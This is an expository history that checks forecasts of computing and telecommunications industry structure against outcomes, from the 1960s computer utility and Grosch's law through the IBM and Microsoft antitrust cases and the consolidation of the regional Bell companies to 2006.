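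Douglas Parkhill, a researcher at the Mitre Corporation, wrote the best-known book on the subject, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966). Werbach (2011) recounts that Parkhill imagined a general-purpose system that would serve many scattered users at once and could expand without limit as customers joined. He offered a range of possibilities for ownership, including utilities that served the public, utilities that served a single organisation, and utilities that did only one job, such as airline reservations. History of Information also lists government and community utilities among the forms he considered. This was sensible, but he covered most of the possible arrangements without forecasting any one of them.

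Paul Baran, the packet-switching pioneer, thought that regulation would determine the industry's structure. In *The Coming Computer Utility*, Baran (1967) wrote that computation was getting cheaper so quickly that the main limit on sharing a computer was now the cost of communication. Users could cut that cost by combining their traffic on one line, but this was illegal unless they all belonged to a single company, which gave large companies an advantage. Baran wanted regulators to remove that advantage, license computing professionals to protect privacy, and ensure that different systems could exchange information. These were recommendations, not forecasts, but he had identified a specific rule that the FCC could change.

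In a later essay, *On the Impact of the New Communications Media upon Social Values*, Baran wrote that technology would rarely hold back new services, and that the more serious obstacles were "self-made", including copyright law and the regulation of telephone companies. He expected these obstacles to erode because "even man succumbs to reason", but gave no date.

In 1965 Western Union proposed to turn itself from a telegraph company into the national information utility. It warned that if the Bell System took this role instead, the country would worry about "giantism" (reproduced in Rough Type's *Cloud computing, circa 1965*). The management writer Peter Drucker (1967) considered where the profits would go. In *The Manager and the Moron*, he compared the computer to a power station and argued that the money in electricity was in the appliances.

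Official studies gave the question little space. *A Technology Assessment Methodology* (O'Neill, 1971), a Mitre report that covered the years to 1985, collected forecasts that one to two million terminals would be linked to computers by 1974 and that the number of computers with communications links would grow 200-fold during the 1970s. Its summary mentioned antimonopoly rules once, as one of an "extremely large set" of things a government might consider.

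### Why large computers looked cheaper

The economic argument for a utility came from Herbert Grosch, an early computer scientist who observed that large computers gave better value than small ones. His rule, known as Grosch's law, was that a computer's power rises with the square of its cost:

P = kC²

Here P is computing power, C is cost and k is a constant. The cost per unit of power is C/P, or 1/(kC), so a computer that costs twice as much does each calculation at half the price. If k is 1 and costs are in millions of dollars, ten firms that each buy a $1 million computer have ten units of power in total. A single $10 million machine would give them a hundred.

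If this holds at every size, the cheapest arrangement is one computer for everyone, which makes computing a natural monopoly. According to IT Jungle (2012), Grosch suggested in the 1950s that the whole world would run on simple terminals connected to about 15 large data centres.

Lee Selwyn, a doctoral student at MIT, tested whether computer users behaved as if economies of scale were real. In *Economies of Scale in Computer Use* (1970), he examined nearly 10,000 computers at manufacturing firms, using the sizes that survived in the market as evidence of which were efficient. He concluded that there were significant economies of scale, and that the most efficient computer might be larger than any then on sale. But he also found that the overwhelming majority of installed computers were fairly small.

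Selwyn explained how both could be true. A firm that shared a large computer had to pay for communications, extra software, administration and the overhead of switching between users. A utility would make sense only if these costs were less than the savings from the larger machine. Greenberger had already noticed that overhead could raise the cost of time-sharing to several times the figure from a simple calculation. Baran (1968), in *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility*, reported that communications made up more than half the cost of some planned systems. Selwyn recommended removing barriers to sharing but, rightly given his evidence, left open whether the utility would arrive.

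Grosch's law may have partly reflected IBM's pricing. Paul Strassmann, a former corporate computing executive, wrote in 1997 that it had never been clear whether the law described the real costs of computers or how IBM chose to price them. He said IBM's sales force used it to persuade customers to buy more capacity than they needed. If the law did reflect IBM's pricing, part of the case for expecting a single giant supplier rested on prices set by the company that already dominated the industry.

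### Small computers and the RCA forecast

The economies of scale in hardware did not last. In 1965 Digital Equipment Corporation began selling its PDP-8 minicomputer for about $18,000, a price that a laboratory or a single department could afford. In 1969 a Japanese calculator company asked Intel, a new chip manufacturer, for a set of specialised chips. *Disintermediation* (Langlois, 2021), a working paper on the history of the personal computer, describes how an Intel engineer proposed one general-purpose chip that software could adapt to different jobs. Intel had a working version, the first microprocessor, by 1971.

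By 1987 Haim Mendelson, in *Economies of scale in computing*, had found constant returns to scale, meaning that computing power rose only in proportion to cost. A business could then choose between one large computer and many small ones for convenience, and having its own machine avoided the cost of communication. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) points out that computing became cheaper every year but was not necessarily cheaper on larger machines, two claims that are easy to confuse. Forecasters who expected computing to keep getting cheaper were right, but those who relied on larger machines being cheaper were soon wrong.

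RCA, which then made mainframes, the large computers that businesses and governments used, missed even the first trend. In 1968 it predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000. There were probably more than 20,000 in 1964, so RCA was forecasting respectable growth for large, expensive machines that needed skilled operators. By 1989 the country had about 45 million computers. In 2000, according to Langlois, manufacturers shipped 44 million personal computers in the United States, 200 times the most RCA had expected the country to have.

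RCA's technology forecast was wrong about the size, price and use of computers. It did not cover who would make them, but anyone who accepted the figure would have had little reason to expect a mass market or the new companies that grew up to serve it. RCA left the computer business in 1971.

Existing computer manufacturers did not create that market either. In January 1975 a small company in Albuquerque advertised the Altair, a computer kit based on an Intel microprocessor. The company's founder had told his bank it would sell 400 kits, and it received about 4,000 orders. Hewlett-Packard turned down the design that became the first Apple computer when Steve Wozniak, who worked there, offered it. American microcomputer shipments grew from about 10,000 in 1975 to almost 800,000 in 1980.

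### How remote computing arrived

General Electric and others sold time-sharing in the 1960s. Werbach reports that the market was worth about $70 million in 1968 and that analysts expected it to exceed $1 billion by 1973, a forecast that proved far too optimistic.

The law also kept the two most obvious suppliers from building a national utility. A 1956 antitrust decree barred IBM from selling data-processing services directly, and AT&T's decree of the same year confined it to regulated communications and government work. In 1966 the FCC began an inquiry into whether to regulate computing sold over telephone lines. More than sixty organisations submitted over three thousand pages of comments, and the FCC took until 1971 to issue its final decision. The decision left computing unregulated but required large telephone companies to sell it only through separate subsidiaries. If the FCC had classified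 computing as a regulated communications service, AT&T could have argued that its decree allowed it to become the computer utility.

Remote computing came back decades later as cloud services. Amazon, an online retailer with large data centres, began renting computing capacity to other businesses in 2006. MIT Technology Review attributes the change partly to virtualisation, software that creates the resources a customer needs and returns them to a common pool afterwards. Nicholas Carr argued in 2005 that computing was bound to become a utility. He recalls on Rough Type that many large technology companies and their customers thought the idea laughable at the time.

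Greenberger got a good deal right. He said that a large user of computers might become a supplier, as Amazon did, and that very large private firms might dominate the business. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now lead it, which is close to his "one or two". But no American regulator sets their prices or gives them exclusive territories, and their customers also own laptops and phones far more powerful than the computers of 1964. The economies of scale also differ, since according to The Shape of Code they come from bulk discounts and from spreading fixed costs over many machines, rather than from building bigger ones. *At the Electronic Crossroads Once Again* (2017), an article in the *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*, notes that the term "computer utility" never had a precise definition, which makes it easy to credit the forecasters of the 1960s with more than they said.

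### The case against IBM

By the late 1960s IBM had about 70 per cent of the American market for general-purpose computers, by the government's measure. On 17 January 1969, the last working day of the Johnson administration, the Justice Department filed a monopolization case against it. The government objected to bundling, IBM's practice of charging a single price for hardware, software and support. It also accused IBM of selling certain models at unusually low profits to hurt particular rivals, announcing new machines before they were ready, and using discounts to win over universities. It later asked the court to split IBM into several competing companies.

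The government's economists, including Alan McAdams of Cornell University, expected IBM's dominance to last unless a court intervened. Customers who had written programs for IBM computers and trained staff on them would find it expensive to switch. IBM also leased most of its machines, so a rival needed enough capital to build computers and wait years for the rent to cover their cost.

Franklin Fisher of MIT, IBM's chief economic witness, set out his view of the case with John McGowan and Joen Greenwood in *Folded, Spindled, and Mutilated* (1983). They argued that the government had defined the market too narrowly, leaving out many of IBM's competitors, such as leasing companies and makers of equipment that plugged into IBM's machines. They also argued that a large share in a fast-changing industry might only show that customers preferred a company's products, and that high accounting profits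 did not prove monopoly. On this view, IBM would keep its position only as long as it kept making better or cheaper computers.

Richard DeLamarter, an economist who had worked on the case for the Justice Department, took the opposite view in *Big Blue* (1986). He argued that IBM took high margins from customers who could not easily switch and low margins where rivals threatened it, a pattern he thought a competitive market would not have allowed. He warned that IBM was extending its power into newer markets.

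For computing as a whole, Fisher's side was closer to what happened. IBM lost nearly $5 billion in 1992, at the time the largest annual loss in American corporate history, even though no court had broken it up. But the government's economists were right that customers with IBM programs would be slow to leave. IBM still dominates the market for mainframes, which became a much smaller part of the industry, so which forecast was better depends partly on how the market is defined. Participants in the case wrote both books, and Fisher's appeared after IBM had won.

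The trial began in May 1975 and lasted about six years. IBM, the leading computer manufacturer, had already settled a private suit by a rival, Control Data, in 1973. As part of the settlement, IBM sold Control Data its data-processing services subsidiary and agreed to stay out of that business, the market closest to the computer utility, for several years.

Baxter dropped the government's case as "without merit" on 8 January 1982, the day of the Bell System settlement. His case against AT&T had rested on its local telephone lines, and IBM owned nothing quite like them. The trial judge, David Edelstein, was reluctant to let the IBM case end, and an appeals court had to order him to close it. A forecaster in 1975 who expected the government to break up both dominant companies, or neither, would have been wrong about one of them.

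### Selling software separately

In June 1969, five months after the government sued, IBM announced that it would charge separately for most new application software, training and engineering help. It cut its hardware prices by 3 per cent and continued to include basic operating software with the hardware. The change made it easier for independent software companies to compete, since their rivals' programs no longer seemed to be free. Their industry already existed but was small. Campbell-Kelly (1995) puts the turnover of all American software firms in 1970 at less than half a billion dollars.

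IBM said publicly in December 1968 that it would change its pricing, before the government filed the lawsuit that might seem to have forced the change. IBM also had commercial reasons to do so. Software was becoming more expensive to write, and customers increasingly differed in how much help they needed, which made a single price harder to set. Fisher and his co-authors treated unbundling as a response to these market changes.

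But the Justice Department was already investigating IBM in 1968, and rivals were preparing to sue. Watts Humphrey, who managed software development at IBM, recalled in *Software Unbundling* (2002) that the company's general counsel, Burke Marshall, considered the single price a serious antitrust risk. Humphrey was writing more than thirty years later, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the lawyers' role. Antitrust pressure therefore probably affected the decision, or at least its timing, although the January lawsuit cannot have started it.

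### The IBM personal computer

IBM's personal computer had a larger effect on the industry's structure. In July 1980 an IBM manager, William Lowe, told the company's top executives that IBM would have to buy its way into the business because "we can't do this within the culture of IBM". The executives refused to put IBM's name on someone else's computer, but gave Lowe a small independent team and a year to bring one to market.

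The team met the deadline by buying most of the parts, and even IBM's own factories had to bid against outsiders to supply them. It took the microprocessor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, then a small software company, after failing to reach terms with the developer of the leading alternative. IBM sold its version of the operating system for $60, a third of the price of the cheapest competing product, but let Microsoft license the same software to other manufacturers.

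IBM launched the computer in August 1981, and sales exceeded its forecasts by about 500 per cent. By 1983 it had 26 per cent of the market. But companies such as Compaq learned to build compatible machines without infringing IBM's copyright, and by 1986 more than half of the IBM-compatible computers sold came from other manufacturers. Langlois remarks that a student of business history might have expected a large, vertically integrated company to take over instead, as IBM had done with mainframes. All the compatible machines needed an operating system and a microprocessor, and Microsoft became powerful enough that the government later sued it for monopolization too.

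The legal scholar Tim Wu argues in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that the antitrust case made IBM more cautious, which helped companies like Microsoft. IBM was still on trial when it designed its personal computer, and the government had accused it of using its hardware to control the market for software, so buying Microsoft or insisting on exclusive rights to its software would have been risky. IBM agreed to buy a 12 per cent stake in Intel in December 1982, less than a year after the government dropped the case, which gives Wu's argument some support.

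Langlois gives a simpler explanation. The team had one year, IBM's internal procedures were slow, and outside suppliers already had suitable parts. IBM left Microsoft free to sell to others because it did not imagine that personal computers would threaten its main business. It was more careful with Intel, insisting on a second source for the microprocessor to avoid depending on one supplier. IBM also used copyright to stop the first companies that copied its machine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it wanted an open design to satisfy the government.

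The deadline is enough to explain why IBM bought parts from outside, but not fully why it let Microsoft keep the right to sell the software to competitors. The lawsuit may have influenced that decision, but Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, also insisted on the right, and IBM thought it was giving up very little.

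## Local telephone competition and the mergers that followed, 1985 to 2006

After AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984, regulators and investors needed to know whether the seven regional monopolies that inherited them would last. Some forecasters therefore wrote directly about industry structure, so their claims can be checked, but this was still unusual. *The Critical Trends and Issues*, a chapter of a telecommunications report from the early 1990s, made seven ten-year projections on subjects such as optical switching, expert systems and wireless networks. None covered how many companies would supply these technologies, although the chapter quoted a 1992 forecast that competition would increase the number of providers.

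### Huber's geodesic network

Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer, wrote *The geodesic network* (1987), a study of telephone competition that the U.S. Department of Justice commissioned for its review of the AT&T breakup. In the old network, calls passed up a hierarchy to a few central switches, and whoever owned those switches controlled the traffic. Marvel (1987) explained in *Organization and Competition in Telecommunications* that cheaper switching and better transmission had made many other routes possible. Huber compared the result to a geodesic dome, in which many short struts connect many points. Since switches were computers, he expected microprocessors to break up the local telephone monopoly much as they had displaced the mainframe.

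In 1987 the regional companies asked Judge Greene to let them into long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and information services, arguing that they no longer had a monopoly on local lines. Greene (1987), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, countered with Huber's own figures, which showed that only one customer in a million bypassed the local companies to reach a long-distance carrier, and that these customers generated 0.1 per cent of the traffic. The Justice Department had found 24 such customers nationwide.

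Greene then predicted that even if every state immediately repealed its ban on local competition, the monopolies would survive almost unchanged, because nobody could afford to duplicate the wires. He thought only a new technology for reaching customers would end them. Huber agreed about the present and about what could change it, but he thought the change was coming soon.

In *Telephones, Competition, and the Candice Coated Monopoly* (1993), Huber named radio as the main threat to local monopolies. Cellular companies had invested about $1,000 per subscriber, a figure he expected to fall, while a copper line cost $1,500 to $2,500 and was not getting cheaper. He also expected competition from cable television companies, whose wires ran past more than 90 per cent of homes, and predicted that competition would "sweep through the local exchange" during the 1990s.

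He expected the reverse in long-distance service, where optical fibre had replaced microwave radio. A fibre cable costs a great deal to lay and almost nothing to use, so the carrier with the most traffic has the lowest average cost. On his figures, AT&T needed $300 a year from each voice circuit. If it kept the circuit full for eight hours a day on 250 business days, it would need to charge

$300 ÷ (250 × 480 minutes) = $0.0025 per minute,

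or a quarter of a cent, when ordinary customers were paying about 20 cents. AT&T's rivals served less than a third of the market but had enough capacity for 146 per cent of it. Huber concluded that long-distance service was a natural monopoly, and that MCI and Sprint survived only because the FCC protected them from AT&T. He disclosed that he had consulted for a law firm representing the regional companies, which stood to gain if regulators believed him on both points.

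Huber was right that radio and cable would break the local monopoly but wrong about when. At the end of 1999 competitors still had only about 4 per cent of local telephone lines. He was also wrong that AT&T would lose no more of the long-distance market. Its share fell from roughly 60 per cent in 1993 to about 40 per cent by 2000. He expected that investors would not finance more national fibre networks, but Qwest, Level 3 and others built them within a few years.

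Some of his other predictions were very good. He expected AT&T to merge with McCaw, the largest cellular company, and it did in 1994. He thought it would take a decade or more to dismantle the rules that the breakup had created, and regulators did not lift the ban on long-distance service by a regional company in the last remaining state until December 2003. He also warned that real price competition in long distance would ruin carriers and might bring in the regional companies. Both happened, but he expected AT&T to end up dominant and regulated again, and instead a regional company bought it. It is unclear whether fibre made long distance a natural monopoly, because several networks survived under new owners.

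Lightwave's *The Internet* (1999), a trade magazine article, surely went too far in claiming that the deregulation of the 1990s could not have happened without Huber's metaphor, given how hard the telephone companies were lobbying. The article also defended his warning about long-distance monopoly by citing a study in which four backbone networks handled 70 per cent of the data sent to nearly 21,000 internet destinations. But the researchers sent all the data from San Diego, where CerfNet, the network with the largest share, was based.

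### Canadian scenarios for 2000

Canada's telephone companies were also regional monopolies, some private and some owned by provinces. *Alternative Futures* (McPhail and Downey, 1985), a study for the federal Department of Communications, described two paths for technology, three market structures and four systems of regulation, which could combine in 24 ways. McPhail and Downey built five scenarios for 2000 from these combinations and sent them to people in the industry. They described the market structures as "trends or themes, rather than predictions of actual outcomes". The marks below therefore show how closely each claim matched Canada in 2000, and a claim marked wrong isn't necessarily a mistake in the study.

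| Claim about 2000 | Market structure it belongs to | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies compete in long distance | National and international competition | Right | The federal regulator allowed it in 1992 |
| Local service remains a regulated monopoly | Minimal and national competition | Unclear | The regulator opened it in 1997, but the old companies still had nearly all the lines |
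| Teleglobe keeps its overseas monopoly | National competition | Wrong | The monopoly ended in 1998 |
| American carriers enter every part of the market | International competition | Wrong | A 1993 law required Canadian control, and AT&T and Sprint took minority stakes |
| Small or weak carriers merge or disappear | National and international competition | Right | Four Atlantic companies combined in 1999, as did those of Alberta and British Columbia |
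| Cable companies have only a minor role, and telephone companies may buy them | National competition | Wrong | They stayed independent and led in high-speed internet access |

The national competition structure came closest overall, and 48 per cent of respondents chose it, against 41 per cent for minimal competition. But their answers were mostly preferences. Only about 40 per cent of the roughly seventy people approached replied, so 48 per cent was probably about fourteen people. Some of the others refused because they believed the minister had already made the important decisions.

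McPhail and Downey concluded that technology was determining market structure and that more competition was inevitable. They were right about competition, but its timing depended on the regulator. By 1985, CNCP, a partnership of the two national railways, had a national microwave network and had applied to compete with the telephone companies in long-distance calling. The regulator rejected the application five months after the study appeared. In 1992, it approved an application from the same company, by then called Unitel. Knowing exactly what CNCP's equipment could do would not have enabled a forecaster to predict the seven-year delay.

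### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

In the United States, Congress replaced the court's rules with the Telecommunications Act, which President Clinton signed on 8 February 1996. According to Chessler (1996), in *Workable Competition*, the act's approach to local service was to remove the laws that kept competitors out and force the telephone companies to deal with them. State commissions would arbitrate if the two sides could not agree.

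An entrant could build its own network and connect it to the incumbent's, or buy the incumbent's service at a wholesale discount and resell it. It could also lease parts of the incumbent's network, such as the wire to a customer's home, and combine them with its own switches. The FCC based the lease prices on what an efficient new network would cost, which was often less than the incumbents had spent on theirs. The idea was that entrants could win customers first and build later, which would address Greene's objection that nobody could afford to duplicate the wires.

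In return, each regional company could sell long-distance service to its own local customers once it had opened its network. It had to apply state by state and satisfy a fourteen-point checklist. Greene had rejected a similar arrangement in 1987 because he didn't want to judge local conditions across the country and suspected that the restrictions would eventually be lifted all at once. Congress gave the job of reviewing local conditions to the FCC.

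The law also required the FCC to give special weight to the Justice Department's "predictive judgments" about what would happen to competition if a regional company entered long distance (Reams and Manz, *Federal Telecommunications Law*, 1997). The department asked an economist to work out the conditions for approval (Schwartz, *Affidavit*) and settled on a test of whether the local market was irreversibly open. The FCC rejected every application until December 1999, when it let Bell Atlantic offer long-distance service in New York.

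In 1994 Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the administration's proposed reforms would help create about 1.4 million jobs in telecommunications and information by 2003. The WEFA Group, a forecasting firm working for the regional companies, predicted that reform would create 3.4 million jobs across the economy over ten years and save consumers about $550 billion. When Clinton signed the law, he promised lower prices and more choice in both telephone and cable service.

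Telecommunications employment did rise, from roughly one million in 1996 to 1.4 million in 2001, but by 2006 it had fallen back to little more than a million. The larger totals included other industries and can't be checked in the same way. The savings are even harder to judge because they depend on what prices would have been without the law. Long-distance calls became much cheaper, though their prices were already falling before 1996, while basic local rates and cable bills went up.

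### Shaw's five futures

Later in 1996, Shaw described five scenarios for 2007 in *Future Scenarios for the Telecom Industry* and declined to call any of them more likely than the others. In the first, which Congress wanted, the number of providers kept growing and prices might fall by half or more. This scenario described the late 1990s well but was wrong by 2007, when the number of large telephone companies had fallen.

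Shaw's consolidation scenario was right. He based it on the airlines, where deregulation in 1978 led to new competitors and lower prices, and then to mergers. He expected four or five companies to hold at least 60 per cent of the telecommunications market by 2010, and elsewhere suggested that three to five might hold 80 per cent. He did not define the market, but four mobile companies had more than 80 per cent of American subscribers by the end of 2006. Local telephone companies had merged even faster than he expected.

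In another scenario, free calls over the internet drove prices so low that no company would maintain the network. Long-distance prices did collapse, and several carriers failed as a result, but the survivors kept investing, so the prediction about industry structure was wrong. Shaw also described a period of chaos followed by stability. He was right that weak companies would fail before 2005, but wrong that electricity companies would take over maintaining the wires by 2008. The remaining scenario, in which customers dictated what companies produced, was mostly about marketing. It predicted new entrants only if existing companies failed to satisfy their customers, which is too vague to judge right or wrong.

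These five scenarios included both more companies and fewer, so one of them was almost certain to be right. Someone who gave them equal weight would have put the chance of consolidation at only one in five. But Shaw's comparison with airlines produced a better forecast of industry structure than the supply-and-demand reasoning behind the official promises, and anyone could have made that comparison in 1996.

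### The entrants' rise and collapse

Investors put tens of billions of dollars into new local telephone companies in the late 1990s. Many of the companies borrowed heavily to build networks in the same business districts and could not pay their debts when investors stopped lending in 2000. ICG, Winstar, Covad, McLeodUSA and XO had all gone bankrupt by the middle of 2002. WorldCom, which had bought MCI in 1998, went bankrupt in July 2002 after an accounting fraud. It was the largest bankruptcy in American history at the time.

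The entrants said that incumbents had obstructed them, for example by delaying connections, and the incumbents said that cheap leases had encouraged companies with no sound business. Both complaints had some basis. But the number of lines that competitors served grew through the bankruptcies, from about 15 million at the end of 2000 to 33 million four years later, so it is hard to blame the failures on a lack of access to the incumbents' networks. Most of the failed companies had borrowed too much for the revenue they could earn.

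At the end of 2004, about half of the competitors' lines were complete connections leased from the incumbent. AT&T and MCI leased these connections to sell local service to households without building their own lines. In March 2004 a federal appeals court threw out the FCC rules that made this possible, and in June the Bush administration decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. In July AT&T announced that it would stop seeking new residential customers. Competitors' share of local lines reached about 19 per cent in mid-2005 and then began to fall.

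### From seven companies to three

The regional companies started merging almost as soon as the law passed. SBC, formerly Southwestern Bell, agreed to buy Pacific Telesis in April 1996, and Bell Atlantic and NYNEX announced their merger the same month.

| Regional company in 1984 | What happened to it | Owner at the end of 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Southwestern Bell (later SBC) | Bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name | AT&T |
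| Pacific Telesis | Sold to SBC, 1997 | AT&T |
| Ameritech | Sold to SBC, 1999 | AT&T |
| BellSouth | Sold to the renamed AT&T, December 2006 | AT&T |
| Bell Atlantic | Merged with GTE and became Verizon, 2000 | Verizon |
| NYNEX | Merged with Bell Atlantic, 1997 | Verizon |
| US West | Sold to Qwest, a long-distance company, 2000 | Qwest |

In 1997, when AT&T and SBC were discussing a merger, the FCC's chairman, Reed Hundt, called such a combination "unthinkable", meaning that regulators should not allow it. The talks ended. But by 2005 the regional companies could sell long distance themselves, AT&T had stopped seeking new household customers, and Hundt had left the FCC. SBC bought AT&T for about $16 billion, and Verizon bought MCI soon afterwards. The Justice Department approved both deals but required the buyers to give competitors access to certain fibre lines. It approved the merged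 AT&T's later purchase of BellSouth without conditions.

A national concentration figure is misleading for these mergers because each company served a separate territory. If the seven companies had been the same size and had shared the whole country, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would have risen from 1,429 in 1984 to 4,286 by the end of 2006, when AT&T had four of the seven territories, Verizon two and Qwest one. But a household in Chicago could buy local service from Ameritech before SBC bought that company, and from SBC afterwards. If there were no other suppliers, the index for that household was 10,000 both times.

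The mergers between local telephone companies removed potential competitors, although these companies had rarely tried to enter each other's territories. To get approval for the Ameritech purchase, SBC promised the FCC that it would offer local service in 30 markets outside its region, but it won few customers there. AT&T and MCI, by contrast, had been selling local service in their buyers' territories, so customers there lost an actual competitor when the two companies were bought.

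### Cable and mobile competition

Defenders of the mergers replied that competition had come from outside the telephone industry. The FCC counted about 193 million local telephone lines nationwide at the end of 2000 and 167 million at the end of 2006. Incumbents' own lines fell by nearly a quarter, from about 181 million at the end of 1999 to about 139 million at the end of 2006. By then, over nine million households bought telephone service from cable companies, and there were about 230 million mobile subscriptions. In a federal health survey in late 2006, roughly one household in eight had a mobile phone and no landline.

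These figures fit the forecasts of the 1980s quite well. Brown was right in 1989 to expect no large-scale competition for the local companies within ten years. Greene was right that changing the law would not be enough without another way to reach customers. Much of the competition that depended on leased lines disappeared when the leasing rules changed, while cable companies, which already had their own wires, kept growing. Huber was eventually right about radio, but it took until 2016 for half of American households to replace their landlines with mobile phones.

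However, the regional companies kept some of the customers who cancelled lines. Many households cancelled a second line used for dial-up internet when they bought a faster connection from the same telephone company. Others switched to mobile service from Cingular, which SBC and BellSouth owned jointly, or from Verizon Wireless, which Verizon controlled. At the end of 2006, these two carriers had just over half of the country's mobile subscribers. The customers who left for cable, Sprint or T-Mobile are better evidence of competition, because they stopped paying the regional companies.

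Businesses that needed dedicated high-capacity lines had fewer alternatives, because mobile phones could not replace these lines and cable networks mostly served homes. The FCC began relaxing price controls on the lines in 1999 because it expected competition to grow. In *The Special Problem of Special Access* (2016), the Consumer Federation of America judged that this prediction had failed during the following decade and put the resulting economic losses at more than $150 billion over the previous five years. The federation, an advocacy group, was campaigning for tighter regulation, and its estimate depends on how much of the gap between prices and costs it attributes to market power.

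## Microsoft and AOL Time Warner, 1995 to 2003

Most forecasters of telephone competition worked from public figures. Forecasters had much better information in two later cases, the Justice Department's 1998 suit against Microsoft and the FCC's review of the merger of America Online (AOL) and Time Warner, which began in 2000. Economists and officials read the companies' internal documents and then had to state on the record which firm would dominate which market.

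### Browsers, Java and Windows

In the mid-1990s about 90 per cent of new personal computers with Intel-compatible processors came with a Microsoft operating system. Franklin Fisher, formerly IBM's chief economic witness, explained for the government why Microsoft's position was hard to challenge. A program relies on functions built into the operating system, so one written for Windows will not run elsewhere without expensive changes. Developers wrote for Windows because most customers had it, and customers bought Windows because most programs ran on it. In his written evidence, *Testimony Of Franklin M. Fisher*, he cited Intuit, which sold the home accounting program Quicken. Intuit needed six people to add a feature for Windows and another six to add it for the Macintosh, but Windows had perhaps 30 million home users and the Macintosh 3 million.

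Netscape's web browser threatened this arrangement because it ran on many operating systems and offered developers its own functions. Java, a programming language from Sun Microsystems, also threatened it. Java programs could run on any computer that had a certain layer of software, which Netscape distributed with its browser. If developers wrote for the browser or for Java, customers would care less about which operating system they had. In May 1995 Microsoft's chief executive, Bill Gates, warned his staff that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system".

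Microsoft responded by giving away its own browser, Internet Explorer, and requiring computer manufacturers to install it with Windows. It produced a version of Java with features that worked only on Windows. It also gave AOL, the largest internet provider, a place on the Windows desktop, although AOL competed with Microsoft's online service. In return, AOL made Internet Explorer its default browser and restricted its distribution of other browsers. The government argued that these actions made business sense only because they protected Windows.

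Fisher's best evidence was a comparison of internet providers between January 1997 and August 1998. Among providers free to promote any browser, Internet Explorer's share of use rose from 20 per cent to just under 30. At AOL and CompuServe, which had restrictive contracts with Microsoft, it rose from just over 20 per cent to more than 87. AOL's customers may have been less experienced, but Internet Explorer's share was about the same in both groups at the start, so the contracts probably explain much of the difference.

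### Fisher and Schmalensee

The Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft on 18 May 1998 (Baker, *Lessons from Microsoft*, 2001). Fisher testified that new entrants were unlikely to reduce Windows' share while developers kept writing mainly for it. Without intervention, he thought Microsoft would probably gain monopoly power over browsers too, and that products outside its standards would then "never prosper". He believed market forces could erode Windows' position if Microsoft competed fairly, but he dismissed as "a joke" the idea that Linux, a free operating system written largely by volunteers, would take much business from Windows (The Register, *Linux, open source baffles MS witness*, 1999).

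Richard Schmalensee, an economist and dean of MIT's business school, testified for Microsoft that it had no monopoly power. Fellows reported his argument that a monopolist would restrict output, charge high prices and stop innovating, and that Microsoft did none of these things. Linux Today's *Microsoft's First Witness Refutes Foundation of Government's Case* quotes Microsoft's account of his evidence on Linux. He said Linux had about 7.5 million users and nearly 40 small computer manufacturers as partners, and he expected it to become a stronger competitor as large software companies wrote programs for it. He gave no date by which Windows would lose ground, and the U.S. Department of Justice complained that he refused to define the market in which Microsoft sold operating systems.

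Schmalensee also argued that Windows was too cheap for a monopoly product. Suppose that every computer needs one operating system, which costs nothing to copy, and that the rest of the machine costs H. If a 1 per cent rise in the total price reduces sales by e per cent, a monopolist makes the most immediate profit by charging

W = H/(e − 1).

With H at $1,800 and e at 2, the price would be $1,800, but Microsoft was charging manufacturers roughly $60. Schmalensee concluded that competition must be holding the price down. Fisher replied that the calculation could show only that Microsoft was not maximising its short-run profit. Each of them could find support in the internal evidence. Joachim Kempin, who set the price of Windows 98 for manufacturers, testified that he had never thought of looking at other vendors. But in a 1997 memo to Gates he worried that high prices might lead manufacturers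 to finance a competing system, although he doubted it would succeed.

### The breakup order and its reversal

The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, agreed with Fisher on almost everything. On 7 June 2000 he ordered Microsoft to split into one company that owned Windows and another that owned its applications, including Office and Internet Explorer. The applications company would then have a reason to sell Office for Linux or any other operating system, which would help those systems compete with Windows. Jackson suspended the order while Microsoft appealed.

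Share prices gave only an imprecise forecast of what would happen. Microsoft's shares fell by about 14 per cent on 3 April 2000, the first trading day after settlement talks collapsed, but the Nasdaq index also fell by more than 7 per cent that day. Microsoft's shares fell by only about 2 per cent on the day after the breakup order, and rose by about 2 per cent when the appeals court overturned it. A 2 per cent fall could mean that investors thought the order had raised the chance of a breakup by ten percentage points and expected a breakup to destroy a fifth of the company's value. It could also mean that they considered a breakup very likely but nearly harmless.

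Lawyers had better reasons to doubt that the order would survive. In 1998 the same appeals court had sided with Microsoft in a dispute about bundling its browser. According to the Cato Institute, that decision required the company to show only that combining the products brought "plausible" benefits. At the hearing in February 2001, the judges sharply criticised Jackson for talking to reporters about the case, and many observers then predicted that they would reject the breakup.

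On 28 June 2001 the seven appeals judges unanimously upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. They threw out Judge Jackson's order to break up the company because he had held no hearing on the remedy and had not justified it adequately, and they removed him from the case. Although Internet Explorer's share was well over 80 per cent at the time, they also rejected the claim that Microsoft had attempted to monopolise browsers, because the government had not properly defined that market or shown what would keep competitors out of it.

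The judges accepted that nobody could reconstruct how Netscape and Java would have developed if Microsoft had not acted against them. They held Microsoft liable anyway, because both products had been potential threats to Windows. But before approving a structural remedy, they wanted stronger evidence that Microsoft's conduct had preserved its monopoly.

The Justice Department, by then under the Bush administration, stopped seeking a breakup in September 2001 and settled in November for rules on Microsoft's conduct. Microsoft had to disclose the Windows functions that its browser and similar programs used, offer the largest computer manufacturers uniform licences, and let them hide Internet Explorer and promote competing products. Nine of the states that had sued refused to sign. A new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved the settlement's main terms in November 2002. Microsoft's *Legal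 Newsroom Archive* lists her final judgments under that month.

### How the two economists did

| Market | What happened | Fisher | Schmalensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop operating systems | Windows kept about 90 per cent for more than a decade after the trial, and roughly 70 per cent in the mid-2020s | Right | Wrong about Linux, which stayed in single figures |
| Browsers | Internet Explorer passed 90 per cent by about 2002, but Google's Chrome overtook it in 2012 | Right at first, then wrong | Right that leadership was fragile, but gave no date |
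| Search | Google dominated, and Microsoft remained far behind | No forecast | No forecast |
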